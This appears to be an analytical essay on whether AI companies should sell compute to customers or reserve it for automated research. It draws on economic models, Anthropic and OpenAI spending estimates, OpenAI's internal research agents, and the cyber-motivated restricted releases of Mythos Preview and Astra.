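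The author uses the table to argue that safety researchers, auditors and other outside groups trying to make AI go well should have access to the company's best models, because they would otherwise fall furthest behind just when their work mattered most. The author also warns that the table probably overstates their disadvantage, since much of their work is not software research and would gain less from AI.

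That warning applies less to a rival developer, which does the same kind of research as the leader. But a rival also has its own models, and if its best one is two months behind the leader's, a three-month delay in release doesn't set it back, because it wouldn't have used the older model anyway. The leader gains most from a delay when its customers include developers whose models lag the leader's by more than the delay.

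The advantage in the table comes from withholding the model rather than from reserving chips, so the table doesn't directly support reserving compute. The same figures suggest how much a head start would help if extra chips could provide one. In the forecast, uplift rises from 9 to 84 between November 2028 and February 2029. If it grows at a steady rate over those months, it slightly more than doubles each month, so a company one month ahead of an otherwise identical rival does research about twice as fast. In mid-2028, a month's lead makes research only about 12% faster. The table does not show how many chips it would take to gain a month.

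Such steep growth also gives a company a reason to wait before reserving compute. A research chip is worth far more in February 2029 than in June 2028, so a company might do better to sell agents early and use the revenue to buy more chips for when uplift is highest. Reserving compute early is better only if reaching the steep part of the curve sooner is worth more than the lost revenue.

### Selling products instead of access to the model

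There is also a commercial argument for keeping the best model in-house, separate from automated research. AI companies sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model, and they charge by the token. In July 2026, Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* proposed that some of them might earn more by keeping the model and selling products they build with it.

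Whether a company should keep its best model to itself depends on its lead. A company that is far ahead can charge a high markup for access, so it should sell the model. If several companies are level, competition pushes down the price of access and the profit moves to whoever builds the best products. Big Technology places OpenAI and Anthropic between these cases, with a narrow lead over Google, Meta, SpaceX and Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. A company with a narrow lead can use its best model to build software that competitors using the previous generation cannot match. Selling access would give the same ability to every software firm that wanted to compete with it. Anthropic has already moved in this direction with Claude Code and Claude Design, though it also sells access.

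Big Technology acknowledges that withdrawing the best models would probably destroy the companies' API revenue just as they prepare to go public. Altman rejected the idea in an interview that week, saying, "I want to put that in everyone's hands." Another practical difficulty is that a company that is good at training models may not know much about accounting, logistics or whatever else its products are for.

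This is a reason to withhold a model, but it would free few chips for research. Suppose a company stops selling access to its best model and builds an accounting program on it. The company's chips still run the model whenever a customer uses the program, just as they did when another firm's accounting software sent the requests. If the program sells well, it will need more chips than before. The company saves compute only if the model writes the program once and the program then runs without it, or if each task earns so much that the company can afford to serve fewer.

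### The premises behind reserving compute

A company has to choose between selling AI agents and reserving compute for research only if customers and researchers compete for the same chips. They were competing at OpenAI in April 2026, when its president told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company lacked the compute even for its two most important applications, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. OpenAI had already given up video generation. But the same shortage means that a company gives up more with each chip it uses for research.

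The extra chips must then speed up research noticeably, and the faster research must produce better research tools before the money runs out. Those who expect this soon gained some support in November 2026. Zvi reports in *AI #193* that Anthropic amended its filing to say it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. A week later, he wrote in *AI #194* that many people had moved their forecasts earlier after a report on the pace of AI research from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Kokotajlo's baseline forecast now puts the intelligence explosion in 2027, well before the dates in the lag table. Zvi thinks people have revised their forecasts too far and advises being ready for things to look mostly normal in 2029. That outcome would be very expensive for a company that had turned away its customers in 2026.

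The case for reserving compute also assumes that the company has little to learn from customers. Gwern thought o1-pro would bring OpenAI hardly any training data, because OpenAI does not train on what business users send unless they agree to it. But training on customers' data is only one way to learn from them. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI now needed to see its models in real use, and get feedback on that use, to develop them further. Brockman has an interest in saying this because he has a product to sell, but Sutskever, who had none, had moved towards a similar view.

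Finally, a company that reserves compute for research still needs outside money to pay for its chips. Readers of *Model access for third-parties* asked how AI companies could keep their revenue growing if they stopped releasing better models. The author saw perhaps a 10% chance that the models of mid-2026 would be the last on general sale. The author suggested that companies could find more customers for existing models, show new ones privately to investors, or ask the government for money. One reader thought they could also keep improving and distilling the models they already sold. So far Anthropic has kept releasing new models, including Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, which Zvi considers the best choice for the hardest tasks.

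Under most of these suggestions, a company could withhold its best model and still serve customers. A company that stopped serving them would depend on investors or the state for nearly all its funding. Dean projects that a leading company's compute will cost about $40 billion in 2026, more than 13 times the total SSI had raised by November 2025.

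## The case for selling as much as customers will buy

A company that sells AI agents can spend the revenue on more chips. If it can buy them quickly enough, it will later have more compute for research than if it had reserved its chips for research from the start. People who favour selling also have arguments that do not depend on how quickly the company can buy chips. They think AI agents are worth more in ordinary jobs than in research and that customers know best how to use them. They also warn that a company that stops selling would lose its market to rivals and keep too much power for itself.

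### Ordinary work and research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that most of the value of AI will come from it doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy. They disagree with the heads of AI companies, who often describe scientific research as the main benefit. They make this argument in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI.

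Erdil and Barnett begin with past growth. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 percentage points of this to research that private firms funded. Erdil and Barnett add about the same amount for public research, for a total of 0.4 points, or roughly 20% of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more machines and other capital, and much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

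In the American economy, 10% more labour raises output by about 6%, which Erdil and Barnett think is probably five times the effect of 10% more research. The country also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so AI has far more paid work to take over outside research. Some economists assume that research drives all growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Erdil and Barnett consider this unsupported, but even if it were true, 10% more research would raise output by only about 3%.

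Most of the benefit of a private company's research goes to others, which gives the company a further reason to prefer ordinary work. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect AI companies to earn more from agents that use business software and do standard office tasks than from models that help scientists.

These figures cover all research, while a company that reserves compute wants to improve AI itself. Better AI software would let the same chips run more research agents, which could improve the software again. Erdil and Barnett think this loop would be about as likely as not to take off if research needed only researchers' effort. But they expect AI research to need experiments too, and therefore more compute. They calculate that if effort and experiments were as hard to substitute for each other as labour and machines are in American manufacturing, the loop would die out before software became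 ten times as efficient. They acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate of how easily one can replace the other in AI research.

A shortage of compute for experiments is also a weak argument against reserving compute, since a company can ease the shortage by moving chips from serving customers to research.

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will automate research before other work. Of 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job, they judged that AI could do six by abstract reasoning alone, but only one of the five most important. The other eight involve work such as handling tissue samples and running laboratory equipment. They argue that by the time AI could do the whole job, it could do most other jobs too.

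This is less convincing for AI research, where the experiments run on computers. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons to expect early automation there. AI companies know the work well, they can train agents on their own code, and few rules require a human to do the work. An agent that often fails can still be useful, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones.

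The reply adds that AI researchers earn very high salaries, which matters if the first capable agents are expensive to run. If an agent used $200,000 of compute a year, a company would lose money by replacing a bookkeeper who earns $60,000 but save money by replacing a researcher who earns $1 million. While compute is scarce, research could be among the best uses for agents, even though ordinary jobs are worth far more in total.

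The evidence has also changed since 2025. Erdil and Barnett pointed out that tools for automating programming had not dramatically accelerated science. Zvi reported that Anthropic has since amended its filing to say that AI might soon dramatically accelerate its progress. This is the company's forecast about itself, not a measurement, but Erdil and Barnett were describing much weaker agents.

### Compute in an economic model

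Epoch AI has also modelled how a whole economy should invest in AI. In *GATE* (2025), an imaginary planner controls the world's output and divides it among consumption, AI chips, research on hardware and software, and other capital. The planner chooses the split that maximizes a typical household's welfare over time, which depends on how much the household consumes. Each extra dollar of consumption adds less welfare than the last, and future consumption counts for less than consumption today.

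The planner also divides compute between training AI and running AI workers (inference). GATE measures this compute as effective compute, the amount of calculation the chips can do multiplied by the efficiency of the software. More training widens the range of tasks AI can do, and more inference puts more AI workers on those tasks. If a task has 1,000 units of compute and each worker needs 10, it gets 100 workers.

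Training can also reduce the compute each worker needs. A model with too little training for a task may still do it by using (T/C)^m times as much inference compute. Here T is the training compute the task requires, C is the training compute the model has had, and m is between about 1 and 2. If the task requires ten times as much training as the model has had and m is 2, each worker needs 100 times the usual compute. With ten times as much training, each would need only the usual amount. The planner weighs such savings, and the new tasks that training makes possible, against the work the same chips could do now.

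In GATE, the share of compute for training changes during a simulation and depends on the user's assumptions, so there is no single best split. A simpler calculation in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* finds that an equal split uses the least compute if ten times as much training lets a company cut inference to a tenth without making the model worse. For example, a company using 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could switch to 10 units for each, reducing its total from 101 to 20.

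If ten times as much training instead cut the inference compute needed to a hundredth, the company should give two-thirds of its compute to training. In general, if multiplying training compute by 10^b divides the inference compute needed by 10^a, training should get a/(a + b) of the total. For GATE's range of m, training's share is between a half and two-thirds. GATE's planner solves a larger problem, so its split may differ.

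Neither calculation includes compute for research agents or experiments. In GATE, the planner improves software by spending money on research. *GATE* allows that this money could pay for automated as well as human research, but the research uses none of the chips. The model therefore cannot show whether a company should use a chip to serve customers or to run a research agent. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, say that GATE rules out the popular idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself without much growth in the economy.

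The model is more informative about total investment, though its estimate is hard to believe. According to Potlogea and Ho, the best level of AI investment for 2025 would have been $25 trillion, about 24% of world output. The planner spends so much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI could eventually do much of their work. The figure falls to about 15% of output if developers capture only part of the benefit of research and investors doubt that full automation is possible. Potlogea and Ho cannot fully explain why even this is so far above actual investment. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post announcing the model, advises against treating the model's results as precise predictions.

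This supports building more compute but has little bearing on whether to sell it. GATE's planner invests long before AI produces much, using resources taken from the rest of the economy, whereas a company has to persuade customers or investors to pay. GATE also doesn't independently confirm the argument about ordinary work, since Epoch AI credits Erdil with starting the project and Barnett with contributing to it.

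The economists Jones and Tonetti include automated research in a model of economic growth, where machines gradually take over the production of both goods and ideas. Growth accelerates, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060, because tasks that still depend on people hold back the rest. This suggests that automated research may add less than its supporters hope. However, Jones and Tonetti set the model's parameters from the history of automation, so the model may miss a takeoff that breaks with that history.

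### Leaving the use of models to specialists

Training a model and using it well take different skills. An insurance company knows its claims records, its regulators and which mistakes are expensive. An AI developer knows little of this, so it will usually earn more by selling agents to insurers than by becoming one. More capable agents don't necessarily change this, because they still need the insurer's knowledge to do the job well.

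The case for selling agents would change if they needed hardly any human help. If an agent could set up and run a business that competed with human ones, customers would add little, and the developer could use its agents to start its own businesses and keep all the profit. It would still have to find capital for each business, and its managers would have to judge plans in industries they don't understand. More intelligence might not help much where a business is waiting for a licence or trying to win customers' trust. These businesses would also need chips, so replacing customers might free very little compute for research.

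But specialisation also favours the developer running AI research agents itself, because it is the expert user for that work. Specialisation is a good reason to leave insurance to insurers, but it doesn't determine how to divide chips between insurance and research.

### What rivals gain when a company stops selling

If one company stops selling, its customers can go elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15% to 20%. Even if both stopped serving customers, other companies would still have most of the world's AI chips, and some already use theirs to run models that anyone can download.

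A company that keeps selling can also grow its revenue very quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In April it signed large new compute deals with Amazon and Google. Epoch AI thinks demand from Anthropic and OpenAI is the most likely cause of a roughly 30% rise in the price of renting AI chips that year. A company that left the market might return to find its rivals had already reserved much of the new capacity.

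Rivals would also learn how customers use agents and where the agents fail. These rivals could show investors growing sales, while the company that had stopped selling could only describe its research, which it would want to keep secret.

These are strong reasons to keep serving customers, but a company can do that without selling its best model or giving customers every chip they would pay for. To keep its customers, a company needs a model about as good as its rivals' and enough chips to run it. OpenBrain follows roughly this policy in AI 2027. A company that cuts its customers' share of compute from 30% to 20% is still in the market, especially if its total compute is growing.

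Competition can also affect research. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, market pressure probably led OpenAI to decide against a larger run, which would have taken more time and compute. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so the smaller run didn't mean less research overall.

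A company that stopped selling its best models might lose fewer customers if its rivals stopped too. If a model could carry out serious cyberattacks and nobody could reliably prevent misuse, lawsuits and political pressure might make general release unprofitable. But customers could still switch if even one developer kept selling a comparable model. Even if the company lost customers, it could win them back later with a much better model if reserving compute for research had given it a large enough lead.

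### Concentration of power

If only one company's staff can use the most capable AI, the people who run that company gain power over everyone else. Selling access gives others some of the same abilities. Sam Altman made this argument in July 2026, saying he wanted the best models in everyone's hands. Big Technology quotes him as calling concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in* (2026) reports that he told an interviewer in August he feared a few companies or people would end up controlling AI.

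These are statements of intent from someone with a product to sell. Altman did not say how soon the public would get each model, what it would cost or how much people could use it. In September he told Axios (2026) that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon". A short delay is consistent with his promise, but during a takeoff even a few months could give OpenAI a large advantage over the public. He was also talking about access to models, which OpenAI could give everyone while reserving most of its chips for research.

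Selling access also leaves the company in control, since it can raise the price, turn customers away or withdraw the model. If the best agents are expensive, large businesses will benefit more than most of the public. Letting people download the model would spread control further. OpenAI was among the companies that urged Washington not to restrict open-source AI, according to Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence*. But a company would find it much harder to charge for a model that customers could run themselves, and couldn't take the model back if people misused it.

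Successful sales could even concentrate power. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their stock each year, while the world's total triples. Their combined share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. Such growth may not last, but if it did, everyone might have access to AI while two companies controlled most of the compute that runs it.

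### What the position assumes

Selling as much as customers will buy goes further than staying in business. The arguments from competition and concentration of power support serving many customers, but a company could do that and still reserve a large share of its chips for research. Giving customers every chip they would pay for is justified only if each additional chip is worth more serving them than doing research.

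Selling as much as customers will buy makes sense only if customers keep finding profitable work for agents as the supply grows, and pay enough to make up for the research the company gives up. Anthropic's shortage of compute suggests that demand was strong in 2026, but it doesn't show that demand would keep up with a much larger supply.

The case for selling also requires that the extra chips would add fairly little to AI research. Past economic growth is weak evidence for this because it reflects research in general. GATE also leaves out the competition for chips between customers and research agents. If a few more chips would bring a takeoff much closer, a company could have good reason to turn away customers, even if ordinary work were worth more to the economy as a whole.

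Finally, the case for selling assumes that the company will receive new compute in time to use it, and that the revenue is worth more than whatever its sales do to help rivals catch up. A company that expects a takeoff within months has less reason to accept either assumption than one that expects to compete for years.

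## How companies have divided their compute since 2024

OpenAI and Anthropic have been dividing scarce chips between customers and research for several years. Estimates of OpenAI's spending separate the two uses, and Anthropic's prospectus allows a similar comparison for 2025 and 2026. Neither company publishes how many chip-hours went to each use, so most of the figures are in dollars.

### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

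OpenAI spent around $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Denain and Wu use. About $500 million of this went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and other R&D.

In Denain and Wu's comparison, final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, the two Chinese companies. Both companies had disclosed their R&D compute spending, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. They divided the number of arithmetic operations in a run by the number a chip completes in an hour, then multiplied by the hourly rent. For example, a run of 10^24 operations on chips that can each do about 10^15 a second needs about 1.1 million chip-hours if the chips average a quarter of their top speed, and costs about $2.2 million at $2 an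 hour. The same run would cost $1.2 million at 35% of top speed and $1.50 an hour, or $5.6 million at 15% and $3. Denain and Wu treat that whole range as plausible. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% if its video models are excluded. The estimates are too rough to rank the three companies.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that R&D took more than half of OpenAI's compute in 2024, and that R&D and serving customers took roughly equal shares in 2025. By that estimate, serving cost less in 2024 than R&D, which Epoch AI puts at $5 billion. Dean's figures for 2024 suggest that serving cost about $2 billion, since he put the whole compute bill at $6 billion and the share of chips serving customers at a third. With Epoch AI's figure for R&D, that would make serving a little under 30% of the total.

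The even split in 2025 fits what OpenAI planned to spend. Its compute budget for 2026 is about $50 billion, roughly three times the 2025 figure, which implies that the 2025 figure was about $17 billion. The $9 billion it projected for R&D compute in 2025 is slightly more than half of that.

R&D's share of compute fell in 2025, but the amount of compute it had still grew a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. If R&D had 70% of them at the end of 2024 and half at the end of 2025, its compute grew from about 270,000 H100-equivalents to 870,000.

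These estimates are hard to reconcile with AI 2027. In Dean's table for 2024, training runs take 40% of a leading company's compute and experiments take 4%. Synthetic data and research agents bring the R&D total to 65%. If only a tenth of R&D compute went to final runs of released models, as Epoch AI estimates, those runs would take 6.5% of all compute. The other 33.5 percentage points in Dean's training category would have to be runs for models that OpenAI never released, or test runs large enough to count as training.

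Some of the gap could come from such differences in definition, because Epoch AI counts a final run only if it produced a released model. Dean counts chips in use and Epoch AI counts dollars, but this explains little of the gap, because a company pays for a chip whether or not it is busy. However, Denain and Wu warn that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the experiments' share of actual calculation is smaller than their share of spending.

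Dean's estimate of OpenAI's total compute in 2024 is better supported than his estimate of how the company divided it. He put OpenAI's average stock that year at 250,000 H100-equivalents, and the midpoint of Epoch AI's estimates for the start and end of the year is about 245,000. The split matters because Dean expects a large shift towards experiments by the end of 2027. If OpenAI was already using most of its R&D compute for experiments, the shift he forecasts is smaller than his estimates imply, and part of it happened before AI could do much research.

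### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to prospectus figures reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, attributes $2.38 billion of this to serving paying customers and estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. On these figures, paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the compute bill, down from 44% in the first half of 2025.

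The $8.95 billion total is Anthropic's own figure. The $5.93 billion and the $2.38 billion for paying customers are estimates by Tom's Hardware, which published Downing's analysis. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split. The two estimates leave about $640 million of the total unassigned, some of which may have gone to serving people who use Claude for free. Even if all of it did, users outside the company would have accounted for only about a third of the compute bill.

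Anthropic still gave customers more compute than before. If their share was 44% in the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about $1 billion serving them, and that spending more than doubled in a year. Spending on everything else grew about fivefold, from $1.3 billion to $6.6 billion. Of each extra dollar Anthropic spent on compute, about 20 cents went to serving paying customers. OpenBrain, the fictional company in AI 2027, divides its compute in much the same way in early 2027.

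This alone does not show that Anthropic chose research over sales. Revenue grew fourteenfold over the same year, so Anthropic was evidently earning far more from each dollar of serving compute. If a model becomes cheaper to run, the customers' share can fall without anyone deciding to cut it. The company may also have had unusually large training runs in those six months. "Own use of Claude" can include use by sales or legal staff, so the $5.93 billion may not all be research.

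Spending shares can also mislead because Anthropic pays different prices for similar chips. In the third quarter of 2026, it bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments. This compute "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under multi-year deals, according to the amended prospectus quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* puts the quarter's total spending on compute and infrastructure at $9.9 billion, so short-term compute made up about half.

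Suppose a company spends $5 billion on short-term chips and $5 billion on long-term ones, and the short-term chips cost twice as much per hour. If customers use all the short-term chips and research uses all the long-term ones, customers account for half the spending but a third of the chip-hours. If the two switch, customers still account for half the spending but two-thirds of the chip-hours. Anthropic has not said who uses its short-term chips, so the true split by chip-hours could lie on either side of Downing's estimate.

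| Company and period | Share for customers | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Less than half | Epoch AI's estimate, based on reported figures |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | The same, including users who pay nothing |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | 44% | Compute spending on paying customers |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At most 27% | Compute spending on paying customers |
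| Leading company in AI 2027, 2024 | 33% | Dean's estimate of chips in use |
| Leading company in AI 2027, 2026 | 28% | Dean's forecast of chips in use |

OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have moved in opposite directions, but the comparison is rough. The OpenAI figures stop at the end of 2025, just before Anthropic's biggest change, and cover a service with about a billion users, many of whom pay nothing. Anthropic's share for 2026 is close to Dean's forecast of 28%, which gives the forecast some support. However, that share covers only half a year at one company and could match by chance, and OpenAI's 2025 figure doesn't match the forecast.

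### The shortage of 2026

Demand for AI agents grew faster than the supply of chips in early 2026, and Anthropic could not keep up. The Claude API was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to April 8, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. That is almost 23 hours of outages. The usual standard for cloud services, 99.99%, would allow about 13 minutes. The founder of Retool, a software company, said he preferred Anthropic's model but had moved to OpenAI because Claude kept going down.

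Anthropic responded by rationing. Muppidi and Huang report in *Future in motion* that the company limited free use and raised some prices. In late March it adjusted how much customers could use in one session, and for a time it doubled the allowance at off-peak hours. It also stopped supporting some outside agent platforms, such as OpenClaw.

All of these measures could have helped other customers. A limit on free use leaves more chips for people who pay, and a larger off-peak allowance moves work to hours when the chips that serve customers would otherwise be used less. The reports don't show that Anthropic used the limits to free chips for research.

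However, Anthropic kept a great deal of compute in research while customers were waiting. The outages fell in the same half-year in which it spent at least an estimated $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use. Moving a tenth of that spending to serving paying customers would have increased their compute by a quarter. Anthropic may have considered this and decided against it, or it may have been unable to switch quickly, since a company can't stop a large training run every afternoon when customers are busiest. Outages can also come from faulty software rather than a lack of chips.

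Chips also differ in what they do well. The SpaceX cluster Colossus 1 contains several generations of chips. In a training run, the chips have to finish each step together, so the fast ones wait for the slow ones. Customers' requests can run on separate groups of chips, so the mixture matters less. Tom's Hardware cites a report by the financial firm Mirae Asset that SpaceX's AI business had moved its main training work to Colossus 2. If so, renting out Colossus 1 took little capacity away from its training. The same chip can be worth much more to one user than to another, and a single price for compute doesn't reflect that difference.

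It is also unclear how short of compute Anthropic still was by the autumn. According to the amended prospectus, customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply. But revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million. A company that is turning customers away normally has little reason to cut prices, though it might if a new model is cheaper to run or if it fears losing customers permanently. Zvi attributes the slowdown mainly to Anthropic's models, some of which users disliked, while OpenAI's were improving. If he is right, each chip Anthropic kept for research meant fewer lost sales in the third quarter than in the spring.

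OpenAI was short of compute too. Its API processed 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and 15 billion a minute by the end of March 2026. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, said she spent much of her time looking for compute that would be available soon, and that the company was shelving projects because it didn't have enough.

OpenAI announced that it would close its video generator, Sora, shutting down the app in April 2026 and the API in September. The Decoder reports that it did so partly to move compute to coding and business products that would use a new model. Because this shifted chips from one group of customers to another, it is evidence that OpenAI thought business customers would pay more for the same chips. It doesn't directly show whether chips are worth more in research than in serving either group.

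Google's disputes were closer to a choice between present sales and future research. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a prominent AI researcher. *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes a note in which he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI soon afterwards. People familiar with the matter also said that co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes bypassed the formal process and moved compute to projects he thought important. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, was frustrated at how little compute went to long-term research.

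These accounts show that a large company doesn't weigh its uses of compute against each other by a single fixed standard. Its allocation depends partly on who is arguing for each project, and a founder can change it. The accounts don't establish that Google put its customers ahead of research. The project that got Shazeer's chips could also have been research, and long-term research may have lost compute to work on the next Gemini model.

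Meta had a chance to sell compute to Anthropic when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, to look for capacity. Meta debated giving Anthropic some chips but decided against it for the time being. It may have wanted the chips for its own models or apps, or it may have preferred not to help a competitor.

### Research agents inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than people's total working time.

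An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, agents ran for a combined 24.8 hours for each researcher's eight-hour day. The total includes agents that researchers start and any agents those agents start. The agents did not necessarily do three times as much work as the humans, because an agent can accomplish more in an hour than a person, or it can spend the hour waiting for an experiment or pursuing a mistake.

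In the last six months of the data, researchers still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company notes that its compute had also grown a great deal. The additional compute alone could explain some of the increase.

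Use was also very uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, while the top 10% each used more than $7,000. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, a separate study of agent use across the company, found that the top 1% of daily users were regularly running more than 60 hours of agent work a day by June 2026.

OpenAI doesn't state what share of its compute its research agents use, but its figures allow a rough guess. If a tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 a day and another 40% use at least $600, the average is above $940. If the average is $2,000 and OpenAI has 2,000 researchers who work 250 days a year, their agents would use $1 billion of inference a year at API prices. That is 2% of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026. Dean forecast that research automation would take 4% of compute that year. The headcount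 and the average are assumptions, but tripling the result would still give only 6%.

If OpenAI makes a profit on its API, its prices are higher than the cost of running the chips, so the agents' share of the actual compute bill would be smaller. But when customers are waiting, the API price is the right measure of the opportunity cost, because OpenAI could have sold the same tokens at that price.

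The agents' own inference therefore seems to have used a small share of compute in 2026, even after the agents were running for more total hours than the human staff worked. A company could increase that inference several-fold without taking much compute from customers. The experiments that researchers run with the agents' help use much more, but OpenAI doesn't report how much compute they use in total.

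OpenAI also reports that on August 7 it found preliminary evidence that its new model, Astra, might have "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. It then required work with Astra to move to more secure research environments. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards successful attempts, fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2% for other models.

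The chips that other models gained made up for about 85% of those that Astra-class models lost, which implies that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of these chips. Of every 100, Astra lost about 15 and other models gained about 13, so the total fell 2%. OpenAI's researchers had other uses ready for nearly all the chips they could no longer use for Astra. This suggests that research at OpenAI was short of compute too. However, the episode lasted only a week, and moving a training chip to another experiment may be much easier than using it to serve customers.

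### The restricted releases of Mythos Preview and Astra

Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted access to powerful models in 2026, citing cyber risk. In spring, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, then its most powerful model, only to selected partners, saying it posed a high cybersecurity risk.

OpenAI suggested another reason in a memo to investors, which Bloomberg obtained and Mint describes. OpenAI cited the analyst Ben Thompson, who thought a lack of compute might have influenced Anthropic's decision. It put its own computing capacity in 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4. It also said that "compute is now a product constraint" and that Anthropic had underestimated how fast demand would grow.

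The memo's account of Anthropic's capacity is credible, although the memo was part of a sales pitch. Epoch AI independently estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about two-thirds of OpenAI's stock, and considers it almost certain that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI. Anthropic's outages and prospectus confirm the shortage, which would have made it hard to offer a compute-intensive new model to everyone.

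A shortage of chips doesn't rule out the safety reason, since Anthropic could have been worried about cyberattacks at the same time. Some evidence suggests that it cared who the customers were as well as how many there were. To save compute, Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to anyone at a high price or with a low usage limit, as it did when it rationed its other products. It chose its customers instead, which makes more sense if it feared what some buyers would do. But selected partners also use less compute than the general public, so the same policy would also have suited a company mainly worried about capacity.

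OpenAI's treatment of Astra is easier to interpret, because the order of events supports its claim that it was worried about security. OpenAI restricted the model inside the company on August 7, almost four weeks before the release. This interrupted its own research, although substituting other models limited the disruption. Neither a shortage of chips for customers nor a plan to reserve Astra for research would have required OpenAI to make the model harder for its researchers to use.

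OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations on September 3 and said that paying ChatGPT users and API customers would get it within days. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have its full cyber capabilities. The version for everyone else refuses advanced cyber requests. Refusing them saves very little compute if customers can use the model for everything else, so a lack of chips is a poor explanation for the restriction.

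Astra is also relevant to the dispute over Mythos Preview. OpenAI had told investors that its lead in compute was growing, but a few months later it too restricted its strongest model's cyberattack capabilities. A developer can therefore have a safety reason to restrict a model even if it has enough chips, and OpenAI's finding makes Anthropic's earlier warning more believable.

Neither release is good evidence of a company reserving compute for research. Even if Thompson was right, Anthropic would have restricted Mythos Preview to keep chips for customers using older models. To show that research was the reason, outsiders would need to know how many chips Anthropic expected a general release to use and where those chips went instead. The public record shows that Anthropic was short of compute and gave a plausible safety reason for the restriction, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic would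 have released the model to everyone if it had had more chips.

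## How much faster research would go with the customers' compute

If a company stops serving customers and gives their chips to research, its research compute grows by a factor of (r + s)/r, where r is the share of compute already used for research and s is the share used to serve customers. With 80 chips in research and 20 serving customers, research would go from 80 chips to 100, an increase of a quarter. However good its agents are, the company can't move more chips to research than are serving customers at the time.

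In Dean's table for the last quarter of 2027, training and internal work use 83% of OpenBrain's compute and customers use 13%. Moving the customers' share to research would multiply research compute by 96/83, or 1.16. For Anthropic in the first half of 2026, Downing estimates $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use and $2.38 billion for paying customers, so the same move would multiply research compute by 1.40. If Anthropic also ended free access to Claude, which cost up to $640 million, the factor would be up to 1.51. The Anthropic factors are based on spending, so the factors in actual chips could be somewhat higher or lower.

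The factor was larger a year earlier. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about $1.02 billion on compute for paying customers and at least $1.20 billion on compute for research and internal use, so moving the customers' share to research would have multiplied research compute by at most about 1.85. The gain is smaller for a company that already uses more of its compute for research.

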